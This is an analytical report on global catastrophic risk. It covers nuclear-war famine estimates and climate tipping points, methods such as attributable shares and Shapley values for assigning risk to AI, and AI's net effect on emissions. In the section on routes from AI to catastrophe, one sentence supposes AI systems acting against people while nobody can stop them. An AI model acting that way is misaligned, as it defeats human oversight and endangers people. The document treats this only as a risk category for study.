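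On these estimates, the bombs alone would kill about 5% of the population even in the largest war, and it would take famine to turn the war into a global catastrophe.

The number of people without food depends heavily on what governments do. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop, that each country would fully feed as many people as possible and give the rest nothing, and that people would eat half the grain normally fed to animals. If trade stopped without a war, about 5% of people would go unfed even with normal harvests. That is more than the 4% in the smallest war, because in the no-war calculation people eat none of the animals' grain. If countries instead shared food equally and halved household waste, there would be enough for everyone with 16 million tonnes of soot. With 47 million tonnes, there could be enough only if nobody wasted food and people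 ate all the crops normally fed to livestock.

Jehn cites a more hopeful study, which found that continued trade, rapid adaptation and food aid could prevent many, possibly all, of the famine deaths. For example, farmers could plant hardier crops further south, and people could eat seaweed or protein grown in industrial tanks. ALLFED, which helped write Jehn's review, develops such foods, so it has some stake in the conclusion. Jehn acknowledges that nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war, and other research he cites found that trade would suffer badly even after a smaller one.

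Xia and colleagues left out several things that would make the famine worse. A war would destroy factories that make fertiliser and pesticides. Without these supplies, farm output could fall by as much as 70%, though only part of that fall would add to the losses from cooling. Frost would reach deeper into the ground and could break water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Crop models are also uncertain because scientists have not yet calibrated them for such dim light. Damage to the ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet radiation, but this would add less to the death toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimated thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia after a regional war, with effects lasting for a century.

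### How much soot would rise

Xia and colleagues chose the amount of soot in advance and did not simulate the fires. The main scientific dispute is whether a war would put that much soot into the stratosphere.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from the war in the first row of the table. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. As a check, the researchers also placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 km, and the climate then cooled much as it had in earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effects of soot at high altitude but disagree about the fires, as Hess (2020) explains in *The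 Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. They said it also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which would carry the smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and said that their winds were light enough for a firestorm. But they accepted that the heat from clouds needed more work. This concession was substantial because later research has found that the heat helps soot reach the stratosphere.

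A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on how much material burns. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) simulated different amounts in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. With 10 kg per square metre, the soot soon washed out and did not affect the global climate. With 160 kg per square metre and a hundred simultaneous firestorms like the largest of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Modern cities differ greatly in how much burnable material they contain, and nobody has measured it well.

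Newer climate modelling leaves this question open. The preprint *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) uses a Canadian climate model to simulate 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot placed high above the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 km and was gone within a year. Six to fifteen years after the war, the world was still about 0.6°C cooler on average with 24 million tonnes of soot and about 0.2°C cooler with 12 million tonnes. In the 12-million-tonne case, the first summer was slightly warmer than normal. This independent model supports long-lasting cooling, but the simulations, like most others, start with the soot already high in the atmosphere.

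The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute either. It ran no models and left out radioactive fallout. It found that the greatest uncertainties were how cities burn and how people respond. It recommended that scientists run the same scenarios through several models, and suggested that future studies use smaller wars, with 2,000 warheads in the largest, because countries would probably use about half their arsenals. The 4,400 weapons in the table's last row may therefore be too many. The amount of soot from a full-scale war is also very uncertain. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate of 20 to 290 million tonnes.

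Jehn sees weaknesses on both sides. A small group of researchers around Robock produced much of the evidence for nuclear winter, often from the same climate data, while Los Alamos has not made its data and code easy to obtain. Experts at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (June 2026) discussed volcanic eruptions as a partial test of nuclear winter. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, harvests failed as far away as New England, which shows that particles in the stratosphere can ruin crops on the other side of the world. But the force of an eruption drives material upward, so eruptions cannot show whether a city fire would lift soot as high. An independent United Nations panel is reviewing the whole subject and will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

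For now, famine seems a serious possibility after a large nuclear war, but it is unclear whether soot from a regional war would cause one.

### Extreme warming and tipping points

Climate change could also cause mass death without a nuclear war, though probably more slowly. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists have studied warming above 3°C too little. They saw famine, war, extreme weather and insect-borne diseases as the main ways climate change could kill on a huge scale, and they were especially worried about several of these striking together. They estimated that, with fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Those places would include parts of two nuclear-armed countries.

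Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme scenarios, many of which assume implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that even moderate emissions could lead to extreme warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. High-emission scenarios are common in climate research, as the critics say, but most of that research measures gradual changes, such as lower crop yields, and includes little on how famine and war might combine. Kemp and colleagues gave good reasons to study that combination but did not show how likely it is.

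A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if temperatures stop rising. Scientists recognise more than twenty parts that could tip, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and major ocean currents. *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concluded that warm-water coral reefs have already passed their tipping point, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). The Foundation gives two different estimates, that reefs may stop functioning within a decade and that they will probably die back over two decades. Fish catches would fall as the reefs decline, and coastal families would lose food and income.

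Other tipping points could affect harvests far more widely. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, and weaker currents could dry out parts of the Amazon and shift the monsoon rains that farmers in Asia and Africa depend on. However, the Amazon and Greenland would change over decades, centuries or even millennia, and most such changes are too slow to kill a tenth of humanity within a few years. They could still make a sudden catastrophe more likely by making bad harvests more common and leaving governments less money to deal with them.

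### A scenario in six steps

Suppose stalled jet-stream waves bring heat and drought to North America, Europe and northern China in a single summer, while the monsoon is weak in South Asia. The world loses 8% of its grain harvest. Reserves could fill the gap, but exporting countries ban sales abroad to protect their own people, and prices triple. During the shortage, gunmen attack a town in Kashmir. India and Pakistan are already arguing over river water, and their armies start to fight.

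The losing side uses a nuclear weapon, and within a week the two countries have exploded 250 small weapons over each other's cities. The fires put 16 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Expecting worse harvests, governments everywhere stop exporting food altogether, and aid agencies have too little money and nowhere to buy grain.

| Step | Has it happened before? |
|---|---|
| Poor harvests in several major regions | Yes, but with a smaller total loss than 8% |
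| Export bans | Yes, in 2007–08 and 2022, though many countries kept exporting |
| Fighting between nuclear states | Yes: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 |
| Nuclear attacks on cities | Only in 1945, by one country against another that had no nuclear weapons |
| Worldwide cooling from city fires | No |
| A failed response to famine | Yes, but never in most of the world at once |

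The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 came close to the third step. After an attack in Kashmir that April, India suspended their treaty on sharing the Indus river system, and in May the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. A failed response also has a clear precedent in Somalia's famine of 2010–12, which killed about 260,000 people although forecasters had warned of it for months.

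Xia and colleagues estimate that the bombs in this scenario would kill 52 million people and leave more than 900 million without food. If the Los Alamos group is right about the fires, the soot would soon wash out. The bombs would still kill tens of millions, and the export bans would cause more hunger, but the total would probably be well below a tenth of humanity. The total would also be much lower if the soot rose but governments kept trading and shared their reserves. This scenario therefore becomes a global catastrophe only if the soot rises and governments fail to keep trading and share their reserves.

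Most of the deaths would occur even without the drought. It uses up reserves that people would need after the war, and it might make the two governments less willing to compromise. But the evidence that bad weather leads to war is weak even for conflicts within countries, and both the attack and the fighting could have happened in a year of good harvests. The step from border fighting to nuclear attack matters far more. If the nuclear war didn't happen, the world would face a severe food crisis, probably worse than that of 2007–08, but its reserves could still cover the shortfall. AI could also affect this step, for instance by giving leaders faster but less reliable warnings.

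## What it means to say that AI contributes a share

AI might make the step from border fighting to nuclear attack more likely, but "more likely" could mean almost anything. To measure AI's contribution, an analyst compares the risk in our world with the risk in a world that has no AI and is otherwise the same:

attributable share = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI

Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade is 6%, and would be 4% without AI. AI then adds 2 percentage points, so its attributable share is 2 ÷ 6, or a third. If the chance without AI would instead be 7%, the share is −17%, which means AI reduces the risk.

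AI's share of the risk does not measure how large the risk is. AI could account for a third of a 6% risk or a third of a 0.06% risk, and it would be a main driver of both. The share also depends on the length of the period, even if AI's effect never changes. If the risk in every decade is 6% with AI and 4% without it, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 46.1% and 33.5% respectively, and AI's share falls from 33% over a decade to 27% over the century. Over a long enough period, a catastrophe becomes almost certain with or without AI, and the share approaches zero.

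Epidemiologists have used this formula since the early 1950s, for example, to estimate how much lung cancer would not occur if nobody smoked. Climate scientists use it for heatwaves and floods. Both groups have run into problems that also affect estimates for AI.

### Choosing the comparison world

A world without AI could be one that never developed it or one that suddenly switched it off. Epidemiologists usually mean the first kind of comparison. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) points out that "removing" a risk factor refers to an imaginary population that never had it. A world that had never developed AI would have trained more people and written other software to do the same work, whereas one that switched it off overnight might lose systems that hospitals and electricity grids had come to rely on.

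The comparison can use a baseline other than zero. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compares each risk factor with the level that does the least harm, since nobody could live with a blood pressure of zero. AI companies also choose baselines. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI assesses whether a model would help novices create known biological or chemical threats. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

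In the next table, the risk in our world is always 6%, which assumes that AI keeps improving during the decade. The other numbers are invented.

| Comparison world | Risk over the decade | AI's attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever developed AI | 4% | 33% |
| AI stayed at its 2021 level | 4.8% | 20% |
| AI stays at its present level | 5.4% | 10% |
| Everyone switches AI off overnight | 7% | −17% |

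AI is a main cause of the risk in the first row, adds slightly to it in the next two and reduces it in the last. Four analysts could each report one of these figures and appear to disagree about AI, when they had only chosen different comparisons.

Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that an attributable share is little guide to prevention unless somebody can say how the cause would be removed. In her example, better diets and exercise could reduce obesity, and so could widespread liposuction, but the effects on deaths would be very different. Similarly, governments might slow AI by agreement or by threatening to bomb each other's data centres, but the threats could raise the risk of war.

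AI's share also depends on how broadly AI is defined. Levine notes that a broader definition of a risk factor produces a larger share, provided that whatever it adds is also harmful. In her extreme example, one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. An analyst who counts all automated missile-warning software as AI will probably attribute more of the risk of nuclear war to AI than one who counts only recent systems.

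### Three routes from AI to catastrophe

AI can affect the risk in three ways. It can be a hazard itself, for instance if AI systems acted against people and nobody could stop them. It can make an older driver of risk, such as war, more likely or worse, perhaps by raising tension between nuclear powers. It can also reduce the risk from an older driver, perhaps by forecasting a drought early enough for governments to buy grain.

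Many definitions leave out at least one of these. In its 2023 safety policy, the AI company Anthropic counted only large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that this overlooks indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that destabilizes relations between countries. The policy also gave thousands of deaths as an example of devastation, a far lower threshold than 10% of humanity.

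*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing and near-term AI could cause harm indirectly, by raising the risk from nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately said little about AI's benefits and did not estimate its net effect. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* covers both kinds of harm. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open new pathways. Neither level measures how much AI reduces other risks.

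Calculating a net figure means counting all three routes. Suppose AI adds 2 points to the risk: 0.5 from hazards of its own, plus 2.5 from making older drivers of risk worse, minus 1 from its benefits. If the effects add up, an analyst who counts only AI's own hazards gets a share of 8%. One who counts both kinds of harm but ignores the benefits gets 50%, and one who counts all three gets the net share of 33%.

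Some formulas cannot show a net benefit. The version in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) never goes below zero, so it gives a cause that reduces the risk the same score as one that does nothing. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) uses a measure that can be positive or negative, because human activity makes some weather extremes more common and others rarer. An estimate for AI also needs to allow both positive and negative values.

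Some dangers are hard to assign to a single route. A virus designed with AI's help could count as a new hazard or as a worse pandemic. Either classification is acceptable as long as the analyst counts the virus only once.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

AI and climate stress may do more harm together than separately. Consider four versions of the same decade, again with invented numbers:

| | No AI | AI |
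|---|---|---|
| **No climate stress** | 1% | 1.2% |
| **Climate stress** | 4% | 6% |

Our world has both AI and climate stress, and the risk is 6%. Removing AI lowers it to 4%, so AI's attributable share is a third. Removing climate stress lowers it to 1.2%, so its share is 80%. The two shares add up to 113%, even though removing both causes would eliminate only 83% of the risk.

The shares overlap because some catastrophes need both causes. AI adds 0.2 points without climate stress but 2 points with it. Removing either cause would remove the 1.8-point difference, so each share includes all of it. Subtracting the share for climate stress from 100% therefore doesn't give AI's share.

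Epidemiologists often find that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes add up to more than 100%. In *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the shares of heart disease from diet, smoking, air pollution and other risks add up to almost 270%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes a famous table of the causes of cancer that Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. Its best estimates happened to add up to 97%, and many readers took them for separate parts of a whole. When Peto revised the table in 1985, he put the total at "200 or more", because a single cancer can have several causes.

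Causes can also act through one another. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of diet, which contributes to strokes both through blood pressure and in other ways. Similarly, AI might add to climate stress through its electricity use. If so, a world without AI would have slightly less climate stress, and an analyst who keeps climate stress fixed would understate AI's share.

### Averaging over the order

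To divide the risk into parts that add up, one can start from a world with neither AI nor climate stress and add them one at a time. Together they raise the risk from 1% to 6%, or by 5 percentage points. If AI comes first, it adds 0.2 points and climate stress adds the other 4.8. If climate stress comes first, it adds 3 points and AI adds 2.

A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the risk over all the possible orders of adding the factors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. AI's value is the average of 0.2 and 2, or 1.1 points, and climate stress's is 3.9 points. AI therefore accounts for 18% of the 6% risk, climate stress for 65%, and the background risk without either for 17%.

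With more causes there are more orders, and the general formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of causes, S is a group of causes that excludes i, |S| is the number of causes in S, and v(S) is the risk that those causes jointly add. The sum covers every such group. The first bracket is the group's weight, which is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two causes, both weights are one half.

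Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The causes' values must add up to the total. Two causes that make the same difference in every combination must get the same value, and a cause that never makes a difference must get zero. A cause's value for two outcomes combined, such as deaths in two regions, must equal the sum of its values for each.

*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) used the method to divide responsibility for dangerous warming among 14 influences on the climate. Jansma ran a simple climate model 16,384 times, once for every combination of influences, and added up the warming above 2°C until 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. The effects of each influence on its own accounted for only 77% of the total. The rest came from combinations, since a gas that could not push the world past 2°C alone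 could still add to the excess once others had done so. A global catastrophe also has a threshold, so AI's effect could depend just as heavily on what else is going wrong.

One weakness of the Shapley value here is that it gives equal weight to every order in which the causes could be added. Climate stress and war came before AI, so one could argue that AI should be added last, which would raise its share from 18% to 33%. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a family of rules that give some orders more weight than others. However, arriving last does not make a cause more responsible, and much of the climate stress of the next few decades has yet to arrive.

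The other weakness is that the answer depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose climate stress consists of heat and drought, which add to the risk only when they occur together. If the analyst lists them separately, the 1.8 joint points are split among three causes instead of two. AI's value falls from 1.1 points to 0.8, and its share of the whole risk from 18% to 13%, although nothing in the world has changed. Its attributable share, by contrast, is still a third.

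### What to act on and who is responsible

AI is a main driver in this example because its attributable share, 33%, is above the threshold of a quarter. If the threshold applied instead to its Shapley share, 18%, AI would be a minor accelerant. Both figures come from the same four risks, but they measure different things.

The attributable share is the better guide to action because it measures how much the risk would fall if the cause disappeared. As long as climate stress remains, removing AI would reduce the risk by 2 points. The Shapley value is only 1.1 points, so a government that relied on it would underestimate the benefit by almost half.

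Even so, the cause with the larger share does not always deserve more effort, since nobody can remove either one completely. Suppose one affordable policy could undo half of AI's effect within the decade and another could undo a tenth of the effect of climate stress. The AI policy would lower the risk from 6% to 5%, and the climate policy only to about 5.5%.

The Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility among several causes. If the companies and countries behind each cause had to pay for the expected damage, charges based on attributable shares would add up to more than the total damage, while charges based on Shapley values would add up to exactly the damage that the causes add. But splitting the joint part equally is a judgement about fairness, not a prediction of what a policy would achieve. Levine endorses an older argument by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that such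 divisions are meaningless when several causes act together. That is a good reason not to use them for predictions, but parties who owe a joint payment still need some way to divide it.

Courts often ask the narrower question of whether a particular cause was responsible for a particular harm. Hannart and Naveau recommend using the attributable share to answer it, because under certain assumptions this share equals the probability that the harm would not have happened without the cause. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a lawsuit over breast implants in which a US court required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk, which corresponds to an attributable share of at least 50%. In the example, AI would fail this test because it raises the risk only from 4% to 6%, while climate stress would pass because it raises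 the risk from 1.2% to 6%.

For planners, Hannart and Naveau prefer the probability that adding a cause would produce the harm where it would not otherwise have happened. In the example, this is about 2% for AI and about 5% for climate stress. Both figures are low because most decades would pass without a catastrophe in any of the four worlds. For such rare events, the number of percentage points a policy would take off the risk is probably easier to use.

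### From patients and heatwaves to AI

Epidemiologists can usually observe people with and without a suspected cause of disease. For example, they follow thousands of smokers and non-smokers, count the deaths in each group and adjust for other differences between them. Climate scientists have only one planet, so they simulate it with and without human influence and check the models against past weather.

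Neither method works well for AI and global catastrophe. There is no comparable world without AI, and there are no recent global catastrophes to count. Researchers can study parts of the problem, such as how people respond to automated warnings, but the risk without AI remains mostly a matter of judgement. An attributable share is therefore a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If the risk with AI is 6% and the risk without it is between 3% and 5.5%, the share is between 8% and 50%.

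The share attributed to a cause can also depend heavily on how the event is defined. Hannart and Naveau consider whether human emissions caused global warming. If warming means any upward trend in temperature, natural variation could often produce it, so the share attributable to emissions is moderate. If it means a trend at least as strong as the one observed, it would be nearly impossible without human influence, and the share is close to 100%. Likewise, AI's share of catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity could be quite different from its share of those that kill 1%. Which share would be larger depends on whether AI mainly starts crises or makes existing ones worse.

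### A war over water and a false alarm

Anyone estimating AI's share must therefore specify how severe an outcome has to be to count, what period the estimate covers, what world is used for comparison, which routes from AI to catastrophe are included, and whether AI's benefits are subtracted. A hypothetical war shows how much each of these choices matters.

Two nuclear-armed countries share a river. After three dry years, the upstream country holds back water and their armies start to fight. On the fourth night, an AI system that scans satellite data reports a missile attack that isn't happening. The officers on duty have only minutes to decide, and they trust the report. Their government launches its missiles and the other side fires back. Smoke from burning cities darkens the sky, and over the next three years 900 million people die, most of them from hunger.

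Suppose there would have been no war without the drought and no nuclear exchange without the false alarm. The catastrophe is then 100% attributable to each. Krieger gives the example of brain damage from phenylketonuria. The damage requires both a faulty gene and a common nutrient in food, so it is entirely genetic and also entirely environmental. The Shapley value would assign half of the catastrophe to the drought and half to the false alarm. If the famine also required governments to stop trading food, each of the three causes would get a third.

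| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome threshold | Any war over water: AI's share is zero, because the fighting began without it | Deaths of 10% of humanity: AI's share is 100% |
| Time period | The first month: too few people have died to count as a global catastrophe | Three years: the famine brings the toll above the threshold |
| Comparison world | The same country with an older warning system, which might also have failed | The same country with no automated warnings |
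| Routes counted | Only AI's own hazards: the war may not count, because people launched the missiles | AI's effect on older drivers as well: the war counts |
| Benefits | Ignored: only the false alarm matters | Subtracted: false alarms that AI prevented matter too |

The routes also matter when someone combines estimates. A climate researcher, a nuclear analyst and an AI researcher could each include this war in their own totals. Adding those totals would count the same 900 million deaths three times.

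The 100% share also assumes that the government would not have launched its missiles anyway. If it would have launched them the next morning, the false alarm started the exchange but made almost no difference to the death toll, and AI's attributable share is close to zero. Levine notes that attributable shares usually underestimate, often greatly, how many cases of a disease a risk factor played a part in. AI could likewise play a part in many disasters that would have happened without it.

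The comparison world and AI's benefits matter most when the aim is to estimate future risk rather than explain a single war. Suppose 10% of such border wars turn nuclear when governments use AI warning systems. If 4% would turn nuclear with older systems, AI's share of the nuclear wars is 60%. But older systems also produce false alarms. If 12% would turn nuclear with them, AI's share is −20%, which means AI reduces the overall risk even though its false alarm started this nuclear exchange.

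## AI's effect on climate change

AI's effect on the climate is easier to estimate than its effect on war, because both the harm and the benefit can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). The data centres that train and run AI models cause emissions mainly through the electricity they use. AI can also reduce emissions, for instance by helping grid operators use more wind power. Both effects are uncertain, but even the extreme estimates are small compared with total warming.

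### Electricity for data centres

The most widely used projections of data centres' electricity consumption come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. The agency's newest annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, projects 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA's main projection for 2035, made the year before, was about 1,200 TWh.

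Data centres' emissions depend on how much CO2 is released in generating each unit of electricity. IEA analysts writing in the Italian energy publication RiEnergia put these emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year, which works out at roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The new *Outlook* projects a 70% rise by 2030, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030*. That would be about 300 million tonnes, or 300 grams per kilowatt-hour.

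| Year | Electricity, all data centres | CO2 from that electricity | Share of world energy emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 485 TWh | About 180 million tonnes | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 950–1,000 TWh | About 300 million tonnes | 0.8% |
| 2035 | About 1,200 TWh | About 350 million tonnes | 0.9% |

The shares compare each figure with today's total of about 38 billion tonnes a year. The projections assume that electricity gets cleaner. If data centres still emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2035, their total would be 480 million tonnes instead of 350 million. According to WAM's *IEA* (2026), the IEA expects emissions from the world's power stations to stay roughly flat until 2030 because renewable and nuclear power are growing about as fast as demand.

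AI is responsible for only part of this, since data centres also store photographs, stream films and process bank payments. The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Tech Jacks Solutions, a less reliable source, gives the agency's 2030 figure as about 465 TWh, which would be half of all data-centre electricity use, up from about a third in 2025. AI's share is hard to separate exactly because ordinary data centres run some AI and AI-focused ones do other work.

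Future demand also depends on what people use AI for. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating a video, or having an AI system do a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. In the IEA's rapid-adoption case, data centres emit 500 million tonnes in 2035.

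### Gas plants, hardware and oil wells

New gas plants for data centres could push emissions higher. American developers plan about 180 gigawatts of them, according to Common Dreams. If developers built them all and ran them at 60% of capacity, the plants would emit almost 380 million tonnes a year, more than the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. Developers are very unlikely to build them all, because they often propose more projects than they can build and gas turbines are scarce.

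Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building power plants on data-centre sites. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of these projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. At 60% of capacity, 27 gigawatts would emit nearly 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The plants could keep running for decades, and leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, would add to their effect on the climate.

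The figures so far also exclude the emissions from making chips and from producing the steel and cement in data centre buildings, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out. These emissions could be substantial because companies replace AI chips every few years. The calculation below assumes they add a fifth to the emissions from electricity.

It is harder to estimate how much AI adds to emissions by helping oil and gas companies. They use it to interpret underground surveys, choose where to drill and keep wells running. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud technology, including machine learning, could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an American oilfield. Burning that much oil would release almost 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, because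 extra oil from one company lowers the price and leads others to produce less.

AI could add more emissions by increasing oil and gas use across the industry than data centres do. Burning oil and gas releases roughly 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so if AI raised the amount burned by 1%, it would add 200 million tonnes, more than all data centres emit now. There is little evidence on whether the actual increase is closer to 1% or to zero.

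### What AI could save

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions and four times what the agency expects data centres to emit that year. The savings come from many fairly ordinary improvements. Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let grid operators burn less gas as a backup. Software can also adjust a factory's furnaces or a building's heating and find methane leaks in satellite images.

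This estimate assumes that industries adopt AI widely and that companies overcome the obstacles to using tools that already work. It excludes breakthroughs, such as a new kind of battery. The agency reached a similar result in newer work, which estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers and businesses use. If each gigajoule saved would have released 70 kg of CO2, roughly what burning oil releases, this would avoid about 900 million tonnes of CO2.

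The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic. They estimated that AI could cut emissions in power, food and transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, according to Altiorem's *Green and intelligent*. CO2 equivalent counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect.

About 1.8 billion tonnes of the savings would come from the power sector, where AI could help wind and solar farms produce more usable electricity. Transport would contribute about half a billion tonnes, through shared journeys and cheaper electric cars. Food is the largest and least certain part, at 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes. It depends on AI helping companies make better substitutes for meat and dairy, and on people then eating them. More than half of the highest estimate therefore depends on a rapid change in diet, which better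 software alone cannot bring about.

### Why the savings may be smaller

The IEA warned that nothing currently ensures wide adoption of AI-based climate solutions and that their total effect "even in 2035, could be marginal", in a passage quoted by the sustainability website illuminem. In 2026, the energy industry was still struggling to adopt AI while data-centre demand surged, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many also have poor data or old equipment that software cannot control. A data centre can open within a few years, whereas millions of buildings and factories would have to change to achieve the full savings.

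When energy services become cheaper, people also tend to use more of them, which economists call the rebound effect. For example, if AI cuts the fuel a lorry needs per kilometre by 10%, and cheaper deliveries lead companies to send lorries 5% further in total, fuel use falls by only 5.5%. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from greater efficiency. The effect should be weaker for some uses of AI, such as fixing methane leaks, which gives people little reason to burn more gas.

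Technology companies often claim larger climate benefits from AI than the IEA does, on weaker evidence. Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims about these benefits in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report commissioned by environmental groups. The groups campaign against fossil fuels and have an interest in the result. Only about a quarter of the claims cited published academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Most of the claimed benefits came from older, specialised kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots. This distinction matters because a small model that predicts a wind farm's output needs little electricity, so the world could get many of the benefits without most of the new data centres.

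### The sum for 2035

The following table combines the emissions AI adds with those it saves, in millions of tonnes a year. The harmful case assumes that AI causes all 500 million tonnes from data centres in the IEA's rapid-adoption case, adds 1% to the oil and gas people burn, and achieves a tenth of the IEA's potential savings. The other two cases attribute half of the 350 million tonnes in the main projection to AI and leave out any extra oil and gas. One subtracts the full savings estimated by the IEA, and the other those estimated by Stern and colleagues.

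| Emissions in 2035, million tonnes | Harmful case | Full IEA savings | Highest Stern savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for AI | +500 | +175 | +175 |
| Chips and buildings | +100 | +35 | +35 |
| Extra oil and gas | +200 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | −140 | −1,400 | −5,400 |
| **Net effect** | **+660** | **−1,190** | **−5,190** |

Whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall depends mostly on how widely industries adopt applications that cut emissions. With the smaller additions to emissions, AI would break even if it achieved 15% of the IEA's potential savings after rebound, but with the larger ones it would need 57%. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's conclusion that the savings could be far larger than data centres' emissions but far smaller than what is needed to address climate change. Savings far larger than data centres' emissions are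 plausible only if adoption speeds up a great deal. In all three cases, the savings are far smaller than what is needed.

### The effect on temperature

Warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. AI's effect on temperature therefore depends on how much it changes emissions over many years, not just in 2035.

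Suppose AI's net effect grows steadily from zero in 2025 to the level in the table in 2035, then stays there until 2050. The total over the 25 years is 20 times the figure for 2035. In the harmful case, that is 13.2 billion tonnes:

13.2 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.006°C

The full IEA savings would make the world about 0.01°C cooler in 2050 than it would otherwise be, and the highest Stern savings would make it about 0.05°C cooler. The Stern figure is less exact because the ratio applies to CO2, while much of the saving from food would be methane, which warms the planet strongly but breaks down within a decade or so.

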